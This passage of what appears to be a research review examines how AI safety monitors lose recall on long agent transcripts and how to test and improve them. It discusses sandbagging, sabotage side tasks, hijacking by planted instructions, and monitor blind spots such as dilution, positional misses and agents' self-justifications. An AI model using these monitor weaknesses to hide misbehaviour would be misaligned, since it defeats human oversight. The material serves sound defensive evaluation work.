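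These figures come from *LongSafety* (Lu, Cheng and colleagues, 2025), a benchmark that tests how models answer risky requests about long documents, so they do not measure recall on agent sessions. The benchmark pairs documents from the web with instructions likely to draw out harmful answers. Its safety rate is the share of cases in which a model answers safely both when the instruction comes before the document and when it comes after. This measures the model's own behaviour, but TRACE outputs only a probability that a record is unsafe, so it is unclear what a safety rate means for it.

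The way Hong and colleagues lengthened the context also makes their results harder to apply to agent trajectories. Following a procedure from LongSafety, they cut each document into paragraphs of about 100 words, ranked them by relevance to the safety topic and added the most relevant first. The longer versions therefore include increasingly marginal text, and the paragraphs don't follow the document's original order. This suits a test of resistance to dilution, and Hong and colleagues acknowledge that it is a stress test. But it is weak evidence of whether a monitor can connect a cue with a consequence 40 steps later. Even the longest versions, at roughly 11,000 tokens, are short compared with agent sessions.

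A separate comparison in *TRACE* is more useful here because Hong and colleagues sorted LongSafety cases by pattern and reported recall for each pattern. All four methods used the same base model, Qwen3-8B.

| Method | Sparse | Delayed | Compositional |
|---|---|---|---|
| No extra training | 28% | 23% | 21% |
| Training on labelled records | 45% | 39% | 35% |
| MAGE | 50% | 36% | 33% |
| TRACE | 61% | 63% | 61% |

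MAGE scored 14 points lower on delayed evidence than on sparse evidence, which fits the idea that notes of limited size drop early cues. It did better than ordinary training when the evidence was sparse, but slightly worse on the other two patterns. The 95% intervals are around six or seven points either way for both methods, so this reversal could be due to chance. If it is real, a company worried about withdrawn permissions would choose the wrong method if it tested only on sparse evidence. The table is evidence that the patterns differ, but it is weaker evidence that any of these methods is ready to monitor agents, because the cases are still documents with requests attached and TRACE's overall accuracy was only about 70%.

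### Why a fixed discount does not work

Snippets and full sessions test partly different abilities, and how their scores compare depends on which acts the test includes. In an invented example, a monitor finds any given relevant step in 80% of full sessions and judges 95% of leaks correctly once it has all the relevant steps. Some leaks are wrong only because of one earlier step. In a full session, the monitor has to find both the leak and that earlier step, which it does 64% of the time if the two finds are independent. In a snippet without the earlier step, it flags only 2% of these leaks.

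| Leaks that depend on an earlier step | Recall on snippets | Recall on full sessions | Full-session recall divided by snippet recall |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 95% | 76% | 0.80 |
| 30% | 67% | 71% | 1.06 |
| 60% | 39% | 67% | 1.71 |

A company that measured only the first row and then reduced every snippet recall figure by a fifth would be wrong about the other two rows, where snippets understate the monitor's recall. The finding rate would also change with the monitor, the prompt and the length of the session, and so would the ratio.

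A monitor's snippet score can't be worked out from its full-session score either. If no leak depends on an earlier step, a full-session recall of 71% could come from a monitor that finds 75% of leaks and judges 95% of those correctly, or from one that finds 95% and judges 75% of those correctly. The first would score 95% on snippets and the second 75%.

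## What a fair test of length has to hold constant

Not every test finds that monitors do worse on longer work. In January 2026, METR published results from SHUSHCAST, a prototype test in which an agent does an ordinary main task and secretly completes a side task. METR measured how often agents finished the side task without the monitor flagging the run, and found no convincing link between that rate and the time a person would need for either task. But SHUSHCAST did not vary transcript length directly, and human task time is a weak substitute for it.

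### Human task time and transcript length

SHUSHCAST has six main tasks. The shortest takes a person two minutes, and METR estimates that the longest takes eight hours. Human time depends on how much skill and thought a task needs, while transcript length depends on how much the agent reads and writes. An agent might work out the structure of a molecule in a few lines, although METR estimates that a person would need 16 minutes. The same agent might fill its transcript with web pages while looking up an election result that a person finds in two minutes.

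The same task can also produce records of different lengths. Adding GPT-5's written-out reasoning made its transcripts longer, but the monitors' average catch rate rose from 52% to 80% because the added text contained evidence of misbehaviour.

A longer main task should make misbehaviour harder to catch because it adds more innocent text around it, while a longer side task should make it easier to catch because it usually leaves more traces. GPT-5, used as a monitor, caught nearly every successful run of the clearer and longer side tasks. It mostly missed runs in which the agent could do the side task in its hidden reasoning and only had to write down a short answer.

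Six main tasks can reveal only a very strong trend. A correlation across six points has to exceed about 0.81 to be statistically significant at the usual 5% level. If the true correlation were 0.5, a test of this size would detect it about one time in six. Three of the six tasks are also versions of the same puzzle, so they add less variety than three unrelated tasks would.

METR attributes the lack of a trend to limitations such as the small and uniform task set. Its reading of individual transcripts suggests that length may still matter, because some of the weaker monitors overlooked side tasks more often when the main task was long. GPT-4o, for example, missed a maths puzzle that the agent solved halfway through a machine-learning exercise.

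The threshold added more noise. METR set it so that each monitor flagged 5% of innocent runs, but with only 120 such runs, about six determined where it fell. Six false alarms in 120 runs are compatible with an actual false positive rate of roughly 2% to 11%. This uncertainty widened some of METR's confidence intervals from about 10 percentage points to about 50.

A pooled threshold can also hide an effect of length. If the 120 runs were spread evenly over the six tasks, all six false alarms could come from the longest task. The false positive rate would then be 30% on that task and zero on the others, but still 5% overall.

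Some transcripts were too long for the monitor to read, and METR gave these a suspicion score of zero. This affected 23% of the runs judged by GPT-3.5 Turbo and 8.7% of those judged by DeepSeek R1. The result can depend on how a test scores such transcripts, as it can with refusals to judge. *Telling FIBS* (2026) scores some monitors' refusals as maximum suspicion, the opposite of METR's rule for unreadable transcripts. Dropping unreadable transcripts leaves a set of shorter runs, which METR suspects are easier to monitor. A length test should therefore report how many records the monitor did not score at each length and give results under more than one rule for handling them.

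### Why an average over monitors misleads

Xu directly varied the length of synthetic sessions, from 2 to 64 turns, in a test of whether one customer's data had affected another's answer. In the middle of each session, the assistant stated a personal detail, such as a delivery address, that belonged either to the right customer or to someone else.

When the monitor saw only one session, its accuracy stayed between 49.6% and 50.3% at every length. This was balanced accuracy, the average of recall and the share of innocent records that the monitor correctly passes, so guessing gives 50%. Xu gives a formula for the best balanced accuracy that any monitor could reach:

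best balanced accuracy = ½ + ½ × TV

TV, the total variation distance, measures how much the misbehaving records differ from the innocent ones as a group. It is 0 if the two groups are statistically identical and 1 if they never overlap. Xu drew both customers' details at random from the same pool, so TV was 0 and no monitor could beat 50%. The flat line is therefore not evidence that monitors cope well with length, because their accuracy was already at chance on short records. A test of length has to start from short records on which the monitor does well.

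In Xu's other condition, where the monitors could compare two runs of the same request, accuracy averaged over the seven models declined smoothly as the sessions got longer. But only two models declined, Mistral-24B and Qwen-2.5-72B, whose accuracy fell from nearly perfect on short sessions to barely better than chance on the longest.

If those two monitors had each lost 39 points, the largest loss Xu reports, and the other five had stayed level, the average would have fallen by 11 points, though no single monitor would have lost close to that. Based on that average, a company using one of the five stable models would prepare for a loss it wouldn't have, and one using Mistral-24B would expect less than a third of the true loss. Results should therefore appear as a separate curve for each monitor.

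### Accidental clues

Suppose the leaking web-shop sessions in a test all have 200 steps and the innocent ones all have 150. A monitor could then get a perfect score by counting steps, without reading any of them. It might not use this clue, but its score would not be enough to rule that out.

Some public datasets contain clues nearly this strong. *Shortcut Sensitivity in Agent-Safety Evaluations* (Demirkiran and Ernstberger, 2026) examined a public sample from LinuxArena, where agents work in live software environments. Ranking 576 trajectories only by the average length of their shell commands separated attacks from innocent runs with a ROC-AUC of 0.910. In a smaller set of 270, ranking by the number of actions alone gave 0.947. That set compared attacks written by people with innocent runs by Claude Opus, so the difference in the number of actions may reflect who produced the records.

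A monitor does not necessarily rely on a clue just because it is available. When Demirkiran and Ernstberger compared trajectories with similar command lengths, a Claude Opus 4.6 monitor's scores still separated the two classes well, with a ROC-AUC of 0.896. Command length alone had a ROC-AUC of only 0.607 within those groups.

Records of misbehaviour can be longer than innocent ones even when both classes use the same tasks, because misbehaving often takes extra work. In *ActBench* (2026), all 15 models used more tokens on average in malicious runs than in matched innocent ones, with increases of 2.7% to 20.4%. These counts include cached input, so they are not transcript lengths. The typical ranges of the two classes also overlapped for every model.

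MonitoringBenchHonest, a dataset released in 2026, shows how much work careful matching takes. It pairs 550 misbehaving trajectories from an earlier benchmark with 550 new innocent ones. Claude Opus 4.5 produced both sets on the same 116 system-administration tasks, and each task appears equally often in both. The innocent runs were still shorter, averaging 24.4 steps compared with 27.8 for the misbehaving ones.

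The innocent runs were longer in characters, with tool calls totalling roughly 31,000 per trajectory, against 27,500 for the misbehaving runs. The innocent agents more often used a text editor, which returns about 4,000 characters each time. The misbehaving runs had also been edited for the original benchmark to remove redundant checks. Equalising the step counts would have widened the gap in characters, so MonitoringBenchHonest left both counts unchanged.

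The makers did remove two other clues. The parameter for a shell command was called "command" in every innocent run and "cmd" in every misbehaving one. The two names had the same effect but separated the classes perfectly, so the makers changed them all to "cmd". Every innocent run also ended by formally submitting the work, but only 78% of the misbehaving runs did, so flagging every record without a submission would have caught 22% of the attacks with no false alarms. The makers cut that final step from both sets.

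One of their precautions may make monitors look better than they are. GPT-5.6 Sol screened the innocent runs, and the makers replaced 12 that it rated highly suspicious, mostly because the agent had used a sensitive credential in ways the task did not call for. Such runs arguably aren't innocent, but replacing them also removes the cases most likely to cause false alarms. Kimi K3 flagged 13 of the 547 innocent runs it scored, or 2.4%. If it had also flagged all 12 removed runs, its false positive rate on the original set could have been about 4.6%.

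Dataset builders can train a deliberately crude classifier to check whether surface features give away the label. *AgentDrift* (2026), a dataset of agents hijacked by planted instructions, reports such a check using six simple numbers per trajectory, with no information about meaning or order. The classifier had a moderate ROC-AUC of 0.734 overall, but it flagged 88% of complete hijacks and only 8% of partial ones. If a length test used complete hijacks in its short records and partial ones in its long records, this difference could be mistaken for an effect of length.

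Asking a strong model whether a dataset looks sound is a poor substitute for this kind of check. Two frontier models approved all 40 settings in an early version of Xu's test. A simple count then showed that the other customer's value was the larger or later one in 25 of 28 comparable pairs. Chance would produce a split that uneven about three times in 100,000. Removing this clue overturned three of Xu's findings. In one, models that knew the customer's true stored value had seemed to reach 90% accuracy, but their accuracy fell to 68% without the clue.

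A tester can find out whether a monitor responds to a clue by changing only that clue. Demirkiran and Ernstberger did this with 64 agent steps and had the monitors judge each version three times. Replacing tool names with meaningless codes raised the share of steps that Claude Haiku 4.5 blocked by 11.5 percentage points, and rewording the tag around outside content lowered it by 8.3 points. A placebo edit that changed only the spacing lowered it by 1.6 points. Haiku blocked every unsafe step in every version, so the differences came entirely from false alarms. GPT-5.6 Luna's rates moved by about a point or less, so a clue that barely affects one monitor can still affect another.

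### Clues from joining transcripts

Joining transcripts to make a long one can introduce clues that no real session contains. The project, folder names, user's style and tool-call format may all change at the join. If every misbehaving record contains a session from one benchmark, and the innocent records contain only ordinary coding sessions, a monitor could score well by detecting the benchmark session rather than the misbehaviour.

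Testers can fix this by pairing each misbehaving record with a harmless version that has the same joins. For the web shop, the harmless version could be the same session, except that at step 140 the agent uploads a file that the instructions allow to leave the company. The tester would put both versions at the same point in the same padding. If the test inserts a harmful command into an existing step, the harmless version needs a harmless command inserted there too, because otherwise the monitor may just be detecting insertions.

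*Beyond Suspicious Steps* (2026) pairs 108 innocent trajectories with 108 misbehaving ones from the same tasks. Each pair shares its opening steps and diverges only where the misbehaviour begins. Both classes contain 531 steps in total, so overall step count doesn't distinguish them. The trajectories average only about five steps, though, and pairs are much harder to keep matched when agents run for hundreds of steps.

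Twins do not remove effects that the joins have on both classes. *P6*, an annotated talk on Chroma's study of long inputs, reports that models did slightly better when the filler was shuffled than when it was in its original order. A transcript made by joining sessions could therefore be easier to search than one continuous piece of work, even if every record had a perfect twin. Testing whether this matters requires natural long transcripts.

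### A sound design

The same acts have to appear at every length, or a difference in detection may come from a difference in tasks. *AgentHazard* (2026) gave guard models the first step of a harmful task, then the first two, and so on. Llama Guard 3 flagged 4% of tasks after one step, 12% after two, 22% after three and 35% after four, but only 27% when it saw every step. The final drop may come entirely from the change in tasks, because the four-step figure covers only the 1,296 tasks with at least four steps, while the others cover the whole dataset.

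Each act should also appear at several positions, because a monitor may be weak in the middle at one length and not at another. *LongGuard* combined eight lengths with five positions, and filled each text once with random passages and once with passages related to the needle. The needle, length and position stayed the same, so a difference in results could only come from the filler. A similar test for agent monitors would place the same act in ordinary coding work and in work full of legitimate uploads.

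The matching records without violations also have to cover every length, and the kind of padding should stay the same across lengths. In Yang and colleagues' bank-transfer records, the share of added text jumped at 30,000 tokens for two of the four violations, the same length at which the monitors were supposed to start having trouble.

A test that uses padded records should also include natural ones, although these are scarce. METR (2025) warned that MALT has few natural examples of misbehaviour and that the prompted ones may be unrealistically obvious. One way to get more from a natural long session is to make a short version by removing innocent steps while keeping the instructions and everything the misbehaviour depends on. This leaves the long version unaltered and confines any artificial joins to the short one. Natural records also differ in the kind of misbehaviour they contain. If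 the longest transcripts all contained one kind that was hard to detect, its difficulty could look like an effect of length, so a study of sandbagging in MALT checked for this.

The tester should keep the prompt and the threshold fixed across lengths. They can choose the threshold using a separate set of innocent records, then report recall and the false positive rate at each length. If the false positive rate changes with length, a second analysis with a threshold fitted to each length would show how much of the change in recall comes from a shift in scores. This analysis requires the monitor's scores, so testers should save them along with the flags.

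Counting by step can also give long records too much weight. In one dataset that Demirkiran and Ernstberger examined, harmful interactions averaged 7.3 steps and innocent ones 1.65. A guard model's F1 was 0.902 when every step counted equally and 0.719 when every interaction did. A test meant to answer a question about sessions should therefore count each session once.

### How many records a test needs

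Suppose a monitor raises no alarms on 300 innocent records. Its false positive rate could still be above zero. If the rate is *p* and the records are independent, the chance of seeing no alarms is (1 − *p*)^300. Setting this to 5% gives the highest rate that remains plausible:

*p* = 1 − 0.05^(1/300) ≈ 0.01

If 300 records are all clean, the tester can say with 95% confidence that the rate is below about 1%. This upper limit is roughly three divided by the number of records. The tester has to calculate it separately for each length, because clean results on short records don't establish the rate on long ones.

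A 1% bound on the false alarm rate would not be enough for a monitor that reads millions of sessions. Showing that the rate is below 0.1% takes about 3,000 innocent records without an alarm, and showing that it is below 0.01% takes about 30,000. Redwood Research, which studies how to control AI systems that may be untrustworthy, says the rates that matter in realistic settings are 0.01% to 0.1%, because people could not review more alarms than that. At those rates, a tester has to collect 1,000 to 10,000 innocent records for each one that raises an alarm.

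Recall needs fewer records, but 50 give only a rough figure. If a monitor catches 45 of 50 leaks, its recall is 90%, with a standard error of:

√(0.9 × 0.1 / 50) ≈ 0.042

Multiplying the standard error by 1.96 gives a 95% margin of about 8 points either way. A more exact method gives an interval from 79% to 96%, which is lopsided because recall can't exceed 100%. Even for models that judged 80 of 80 cases correctly, Xu gives a lower bound of 95.5%.

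Comparing two lengths is harder, because both recall figures are uncertain. If recall falls from 90% to 80% with 50 separate leaks at each length, the margin of error on the 10-point difference is about 14 points. A test would need about 200 leaks at each length to have an 80% chance of detecting a fall of that size.

Using the same leaks at both lengths lets the tester count how many verdicts changed. If a monitor catches six of 50 leaks only in the short record and none only in the long one, chance alone would produce a split that uneven about 3% of the time. A 12-point drop in the catch rate can therefore be statistically significant with only 50 leaks when both tests use the same ones.

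All these figures assume independent records, and padding can break that assumption. Suppose the 300 innocent records come from 30 original sessions, each used ten times with different padding. If records from the same session have a correlation of 0.5 in whether they raise an alarm, they carry about as much information as this many independent ones:

300 / (1 + 9 × 0.5) ≈ 55

The bound on the false positive rate then rises from 1% to about 5%. Using more original sessions would help much more than padding the same ones again.

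Most companies could afford a modest version of the whole design, though it would not be trivial. Suppose a tester places each of 50 leaks at three positions in records of 10,000, 50,000, 200,000 and 800,000 tokens, and adds 300 innocent records at each length. Each monitor would read 1,800 records containing 477 million tokens, three-quarters of them in the longest records. Halving the longest length would cut the total by 38%, but the test would then reach only 400,000 tokens, half the length at which Martin and Roger measured the increase in misses.

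## How splitting, reminders and extraction change the score

Researchers have tried several ways to restore the recall that monitors lose on long records, and each remedy also tests why they lose it. If a monitor misses the web-shop leak in the full session but flags it when given the session in shorter pieces, the model could recognise the leak but failed to find it in the full record. That inference is only safe if the false positive rate stays the same, because several of the remedies give the monitor more chances to raise an alarm, and it may flag some of the recovered acts by chance.

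The remedies also differ in what they change. The table shows each one applied to the 200-step session with the leak at step 140. The sizes of the pieces are invented.

| Remedy | Text behind each verdict | Leak's share of that text | Verdicts per session |
|---|---|---|---|
| None | 200,000 tokens | 0.5% | 1 |
| Ten chunks of 20 steps | 20,000 tokens | 5% in one chunk, zero in the rest | 10 |
| A check of everything so far, every 20 steps | 20,000 to 200,000 tokens | 0.7% at step 140, where the leak comes last | 10 |
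| A reminder after every step | Slightly over 200,000 tokens | Just under 0.5% | 1 |
| Five extracted steps | 5,000 tokens | 20%, if the leak is among them | 1 |

### Reading MALT in chunks

A small 2026 experiment, done in a 30-hour research sprint, tried splitting on 553 of METR's MALT transcripts, none longer than 150,000 tokens. Of these, 293 were innocent and 260 showed sandbagging. The experimenters first deleted the message that had told the agent to sandbag. GPT-4.1 mini then gave each transcript two suspicion scores from 0 to 100, with a threshold of 50. One score came from reading the whole transcript, and the other was the highest score given to any chunk of 20 consecutive messages.

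| Kind of sandbagging | Whole-transcript misses that chunking recovered |
|---|---|
| Solving only part of the task | About 93% |
| Pretending to be a weaker model | About 86% |
| Refusing | About 45% |
| Sabotaging the task | Few |
| Reasoning about the task in unnecessary ways | None |
| Giving up early | None |

These percentages are shares of the misses, not recall figures. If reading the whole transcript caught half of the refusals, recovering 45% of the other half would raise recall from 50% to about 73%.

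The chunked monitor's only errors were misses. It raised no false alarms on 293 innocent transcripts, so its false positive rate was probably below about 1%, too low for chance alarms to explain the gains. For the first three kinds of sandbagging, then, GPT-4.1 mini could often recognise the behaviour when given 20 messages but miss it when given the full transcript.

The experimenters also compared recall with length within each kind of sandbagging, to check whether they were mistaking differences between kinds for an effect of length. On refusals, both monitors did poorly on the shorter transcripts and better on the longer ones, the opposite of the expected pattern. The other kinds showed no clear relationship between recall and length. At around 55,000 tokens, whole-transcript reading caught about half of the refusals and almost none of the partial solutions, so recall depended heavily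 on the kind of sandbagging even at the same length.

Chunking also beat whole-transcript reading on the shorter transcripts, so the experiment is better evidence that splitting helps than that longer transcripts are harder. Length may not be the only factor. MALT's partial solvers had been told to leave work undone so that the user could learn, and a monitor reading the whole run may have judged this to be helpful tutoring, while a monitor reading a chunk saw only an agent holding back.

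Splitting did not help with the last two kinds, which had 53 and 17 transcripts. Both monitors scored all of these transcripts near zero, so GPT-4.1 mini apparently could not recognise the behaviour at any length. Some of those low scores may be reasonable, because reasoning about a task in unnecessary ways is not obviously sandbagging. The experiment used one small model, one chunk size and misbehaviour that was mostly prompted, and a stronger monitor might have gained less from splitting.

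### The price in false alarms

A monitor that flags a transcript whenever any chunk looks bad has as many chances to be wrong as there are chunks. If the errors are independent, the formula for separately scored steps gives these rates:

| Chunks | Rate per transcript if each chunk has 1% | Rate per chunk needed for 1% per transcript |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 1% | 1% |
| 10 | 10% | 0.1% |
| 25 | 22% | 0.04% |
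| 100 | 63% | 0.01% |

A rate per step or per chunk can't be compared directly with a rate per trajectory, because one trajectory can contain many steps or chunks. With 20 messages per chunk, a trajectory of 500 messages has 25 chunks and one of 2,000 messages has 100. On trajectories of 25 chunks, a monitor with a 1% false-alarm rate per chunk raises over four times as many false alarms as one with a 5% rate per trajectory.

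Splitting also raises recall through false alarms, because a false alarm on any chunk of a leaking transcript counts as a catch. Suppose a monitor detects 60% of leaks in the chunk that contains them, and each of the other 99 chunks has a 1% chance of a false alarm. Out of every 100 leaking transcripts, the monitor will flag about 85, but about 25 of those will be flagged only because of false alarms on innocent chunks.

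How a researcher splits the text can also change per-chunk rates. *I Can't Believe It's Corrupt* (2026), a study of corruption in simulated institutions run by AI agents, therefore counts a run as corrupt if any of its segments is corrupt, and reports the share of corrupt runs.

How fast false alarms build up depends heavily on the model. Yeadon, Juárez and colleagues (2026), in *The Answer Is Not the Argument*, had eight models check 237 physics solutions for errors, once with the whole solution in view and once step by step, with the later steps hidden. In the step-by step check, one flagged step was enough to flag the solution. DeepSeek V4 Flash then flagged about 82% of the flawless solutions, and Claude Fable 5 only about 3%. Going step by step also raised the average miss rate from 38% to 42%, perhaps because the hidden steps would have shown where an argument was heading. The result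 suggests that splitting can lower recall as well as add false alarms, though physics solutions are not agent sessions.

### Chunks and sharper attention in LongGuard

*LongGuard* tested chunking on six guard models. It split each text into non-overlapping pieces of 64 to 512 words and flagged the text if the guard flagged any piece. It also tested attention-head sharpening, a remedy that leaves the text whole. This method takes the small set of attention heads that most consistently favour the harmful passage and divides their relevance scores by a number below one, which widens the differences between the scores.

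The earlier toy calculation shows why this might work. A relevant token with a score of 8 gets 3% of the attention among 100,000 irrelevant tokens that score 0. Dividing every score by 0.5 doubles the relevant token's score to 16 and leaves the zeros unchanged, so its share rises to 99%. In a trained guard, the irrelevant tokens also have nonzero scores and only some heads change, so the effect is much smaller.

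These are the average F1 scores for harmful texts, with the best setting of each remedy:

| Text length | Whole text | Chunks | Sharper attention |
|---|---|---|---|
| 256 words | 82.7% | 81.9% | 84.3% |
| 4,096 words | 59.8% | 79.8% | 74.2% |
| 32,768 words | 40.2% | 78.1% | 56.2% |

Sharpening recovers much of the loss at 4,096 words without removing any text, which is evidence that dilution is one cause. At 32,768 words it recovers well under half. Chunking recovers far more at that length, but it reduces both length and dilution, so the difference between the two remedies doesn't isolate the effect of length.

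For practical use, *LongGuard* has the guard read the whole text first. If the guard flags it, that verdict is final. Otherwise, the guard rereads the text in chunks, whose size is set in advance for each text length. Averaged over five test sets, this routine improved the main score by 22 points, and the equivalent routine for sharpening improved it by 13. Guards that already handled long texts well gained almost nothing from chunking, while NemotronGuardV3 gained 40 points. For the longest texts, chunking processed about 2.9 times as many tokens as a single reading, and sharpening about 1.8 times. Sharpening also requires access to the guard's internals, which a company renting a closed model doesn't have.

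On *LongGuard*'s main test, chunking raised average F1 from 65% to 82%, but also raised the false positive rate from 17% to 29%. About 58% of the records in that test are harmful, so flagging every record would give an F1 of 73%. The averages imply that recall rose from roughly 53% to 84%. By the earlier bell-curve calculation, a looser threshold with the same 29% false positive rate would have raised recall to only about 69%. Chunking therefore made the guards better at telling harmful texts from harmless ones, although about half of the gain in recall could have come from loosening the threshold alone.

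False alarms grew with the number of chunks, but more slowly than they would if each chunk carried an independent risk. With chunks of 256 words, the guards flagged 14% of harmless texts that fitted into one chunk and 45% of those that needed 128. An independent 14% risk per chunk would have caused false alarms on practically all of the longer texts. The rate was lower partly because only a small part of each text was a test passage that might look harmful. The rest was encyclopedia text that *LongGuard* had already screened with guard models, and unscreened text would probably cause more false alarms. Cutting the longest texts into 512 chunks of 64 words raised the rate to 75%.

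### Evidence that falls into different chunks

Chunking works only if at least one chunk contains enough evidence on its own. If the web-shop user withdraws a permission at step 100 and the agent makes an upload that depends on it at step 140, 20-step chunks separate the withdrawal from the upload, and neither chunk shows a violation. Lowering the threshold won't help, because within its chunk the upload looks exactly like a permitted one.

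Repeating part of the context in each chunk helps with some of these cases. METR's monitors receive the first five messages every time, which would preserve a rule set at the start of the session. *OwlSight* (2026), a monitor for long written-out reasoning, repeats the task and the criteria in every window and overlaps neighbouring windows by about 6,000 tokens, so an act at a boundary is less likely to be cut in two. But its training windows hold about 33,000 tokens in total, which is too few to include both the web-shop withdrawal and the upload 40,000 tokens later.

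*Towards a Unified Misuse Monitoring Benchmark* (Pramod, Oldfield and Bibi, 2026) measures how much worse a monitor does when it sees only one message at a time. In 582 of the paper's simulated records, a user splits a harmful task into several requests that look harmless separately. Gemma 4 caught 78% of these when it saw only the agent's current message and 94% when it also saw everything that came earlier, with a false positive rate of at most 10% in both cases. It caught as many as it did from single messages partly because many of the agents did something openly harmful before the task was finished. If every message had looked innocent by itself, the gap would presumably have been wider.

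The loss was similar when the agent obeyed a malicious instruction planted in a tool's output. Recall was 82% when the monitor saw single messages and nearly 100% when it also saw the history. The monitor often can't tell that an action such as sending an email is wrong unless it can also see who asked for it.

### Repeated checks, reminders and extra training

Martin and Roger tried three remedies that still give the monitor a long transcript. In the first, the monitor repeatedly reads the whole transcript up to the agent's latest action as the session continues. More frequent checks improved detection because a harmful act was more likely to be near the end of the transcript when the monitor read it. These checks don't shorten the text before the act and hardly change the act's share of the transcript, so the gain suggests that the act's position is a separate cause of misses.

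Repeated checks can at best move an act from the middle of the text to the end. The monitors in *Classifier Context Rot* missed subtle acts 2 to 30 times as often at the end of a long text as in a short one, so repeated checks can't be expected to restore the recall of a short test. Checking the web-shop session after every step would also mean reading about 20 million tokens, a hundred times the length of the session. Checking every 20 steps would reduce this to 1.1 million, but up to 19 steps could then follow the act before the monitor read it. Each check also adds a chance of a false alarm, but overlapping readings will tend to repeat the same mistakes, so the overall chance of one should grow more slowly than with separate chunks.

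The second remedy inserts a reminder after every tool call to look for malicious actions. The reminders helped the monitors catch the obvious inserted commands in long transcripts, even though adding reminders made the transcripts slightly longer. This is further evidence that the models could judge these commands correctly but often overlooked them.

Reminders did not help with the subtle MonitorBench acts, which had 300,000 tokens of padding on each side. A reminder can point the monitor to a firewall change, but the monitor still has to connect the change with instructions elsewhere in the transcript to detect that it isn't part of the agent's task. Yes-or-no verdicts can't confirm that the monitors failed at this step.

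For the third remedy, Martin and Roger trained GPT-4.1 further on transcripts of about 65,000 tokens. One training set consisted of genuine transcripts with one-line attacks inserted, and used the same prompt as the test. Training on this set greatly improved detection of inserted commands, which closely resembled the training examples, but produced no statistically significant improvement on padded MonitorBench transcripts. The model may mainly have learned to notice commands that look out of place.

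The other training set contained no attacks, only generated logs, such as a company's record of approved spending, with a policy on which employees needed approval for which purchases. Training on these slightly improved the detection of inserted commands but made the model worse on padded MonitorBench transcripts. Adding more varied logs did not help. The large gain from the first set suggests that GPT-4.1 could do more than it showed without training. But a company that trained a monitor on inserted commands and tested it on more of them would badly overestimate how well it detects other misbehaviour.

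### Extracting facts before judging them

A monitor can also read the whole trajectory, write down what matters and pass only those notes to a second model for a verdict. Yang and colleagues propose a version of this in *Paranoid Monitors*, the study of bank-transfer records. The first model acts as a neutral log parser and fills in a ledger, a short form with fields such as the payment's purpose and recipient. The second model reads only the ledger and gives a suspicion score from 1 to 5.

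For Sonnet 4.5, the suspicion gap on records above 50,000 tokens rose from about zero to more than 1.5 for most of the four violation types. All seven Claude models improved on the forbidden-budget violations. Haiku 3.5, the weakest, gained little on the more complex types. It couldn't fill in the ledger reliably, and the simpler final judgement did not make up for that.

These results count against the idea that 50,000 tokens had overloaded the monitors. The first model reads just as much text as the ordinary monitor and still extracts the relevant facts. The main difference is that its question is much narrower. Each violation type has its own extraction prompt, and for three of the four the model must give a pass-or-fail verdict on the exact rule at issue, such as whether the payment went to the right recipient. The method also drops the ordinary monitor's scorecard, which treated unnecessary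 information-gathering as suspicious, so the searches used as padding no longer count against the agent. Either change could have widened the gap even without the second stage.

For those three types, the gap largely measures how accurate the first model's verdicts are. The second model's scorecard assigns a 1 to a pass and a 4 to a clear fail. If the first model fails a share *r* of the misbehaving records and a share *f* of the innocent ones, and the second follows the scorecard, then:

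suspicion gap = (1 + 3*r*) − (1 + 3*f*) = 3(*r* − *f*)

A gap of 1.5 means *r* is 50 percentage points higher than *f*. The monitor might catch half of the violations with no false alarms, or three-quarters of them while flagging a quarter of innocent records. Only the first result would be useful for screening large numbers of sessions.

Split payments are the exception, because their ledger counts and lists the payments but includes no verdict. The neutral wording stopped the refusals that had blocked ordinary monitoring of this violation, but in some cases it also hid what was wrong, and the second model gave the record a low score. The form has no field for the rule against the transfer, and without that rule a series of modest payments looks ordinary.

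Whoever writes the extraction prompt has to know in advance what violation to look for, much as whoever cuts out a snippet has to know which step contains it. A ledger of payment recipients would not show that the web-shop agent had uploaded a customer file. A company could run a separate extractor for every rule it cares about, but the cost and false alarms would add up, as they do when a monitor reads a trajectory in chunks, and the extractors would still miss any violation that nobody had anticipated.

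### Extract-and-evaluate and the effect of seeing less

In extract-and-evaluate, introduced by Arike, Moreno and colleagues in 2026, an extractor model reads the agent's reasoning and actions and selects excerpts based on what looks suspicious. It isn't told which violation to look for. An evaluator then scores the run using only those excerpts and a description of the agent's task.

Arike and colleagues compared extract-and-evaluate with monitors that saw the agent's actions, its reasoning or both. In BigCodeBench-Sabotage, a set of programming problems, extract-and-evaluate with GPT-4.1 mini caught 16.8 percentage points more sabotage than the best alternative at a 1% false positive rate. For subtle sabotage the gain was 19.9 points. Using the larger GPT-4.1 only as the evaluator increased the overall gain to 31.5 points at modest extra cost, because the evaluator reads so little. The smaller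 model could evidently find suspicious passages, and judging them was harder.

BigCodeBench-Sabotage problems take a single step, so this improvement has little to do with searching a long session. Across Arike and colleagues' three test environments, records ranged from about 1,000 to 40,000 tokens. In seven of eight combinations of monitor and environment, monitors did better with filtered information than with all of the reasoning and actions. Arike and colleagues attribute this partly to the agents' own justifications. Agents often stated their harmful side task so openly that the monitor thought the user had asked for it, even though the record also contained the user's instructions.

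Longer reasoning gives an agent more room for such justifications. A monitor that read only the agent's reasoning caught 62% of subtle sabotage by Claude 3.7 Sonnet with extended reasoning turned off. With extended reasoning on, transcripts were about ten times as long and the same kind of monitor caught 20%. Innocent transcripts also received unusually low scores when extended reasoning was off, which made the sabotage easier to distinguish, so length was not the only difference between the two settings.

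Removing the reasoning worked poorly. Monitors that saw only actions came last in five of the eight combinations and first in none. This fits METR's SHUSHCAST results, where monitors caught more misbehaviour when they could read GPT-5's reasoning. Reasoning can contain both evidence of misbehaviour and excuses for it, so a good extractor has to pass on the evidence without too many of the excuses.

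In SHADE-Arena, which has longer records, extract-and-evaluate helped less because the extractor often treated the side task as harmless and left out the most suspicious passages, which the evaluator then couldn't recover. Ben-Levi, Goldfeder and colleagues (2026) retested the method in *Back to Basics*, using six cheap monitors on attacks designed to be hard to catch. In 621 of the 1,200 failures they examined, the monitor had not detected the harmful act at all.

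Extraction handles evidence spread over several steps better than chunking does, because the extractor receives the whole record and can select passages that are far apart. In the test by Pramod and colleagues, a version of extract-and-evaluate caught 93% of the harmful tasks split over several requests, almost as many as the monitor with the full history. But the extractor has to identify an early passage as relevant. The web-shop user's message withdrawing a permission at step 100 is not suspicious in itself, so an extractor looking for suspicious passages might select the upload at step 140 and omit the message that makes it a violation. Telling the extractor to record every change in permissions would fix this case, but not a leak that depends on another kind of early cue.
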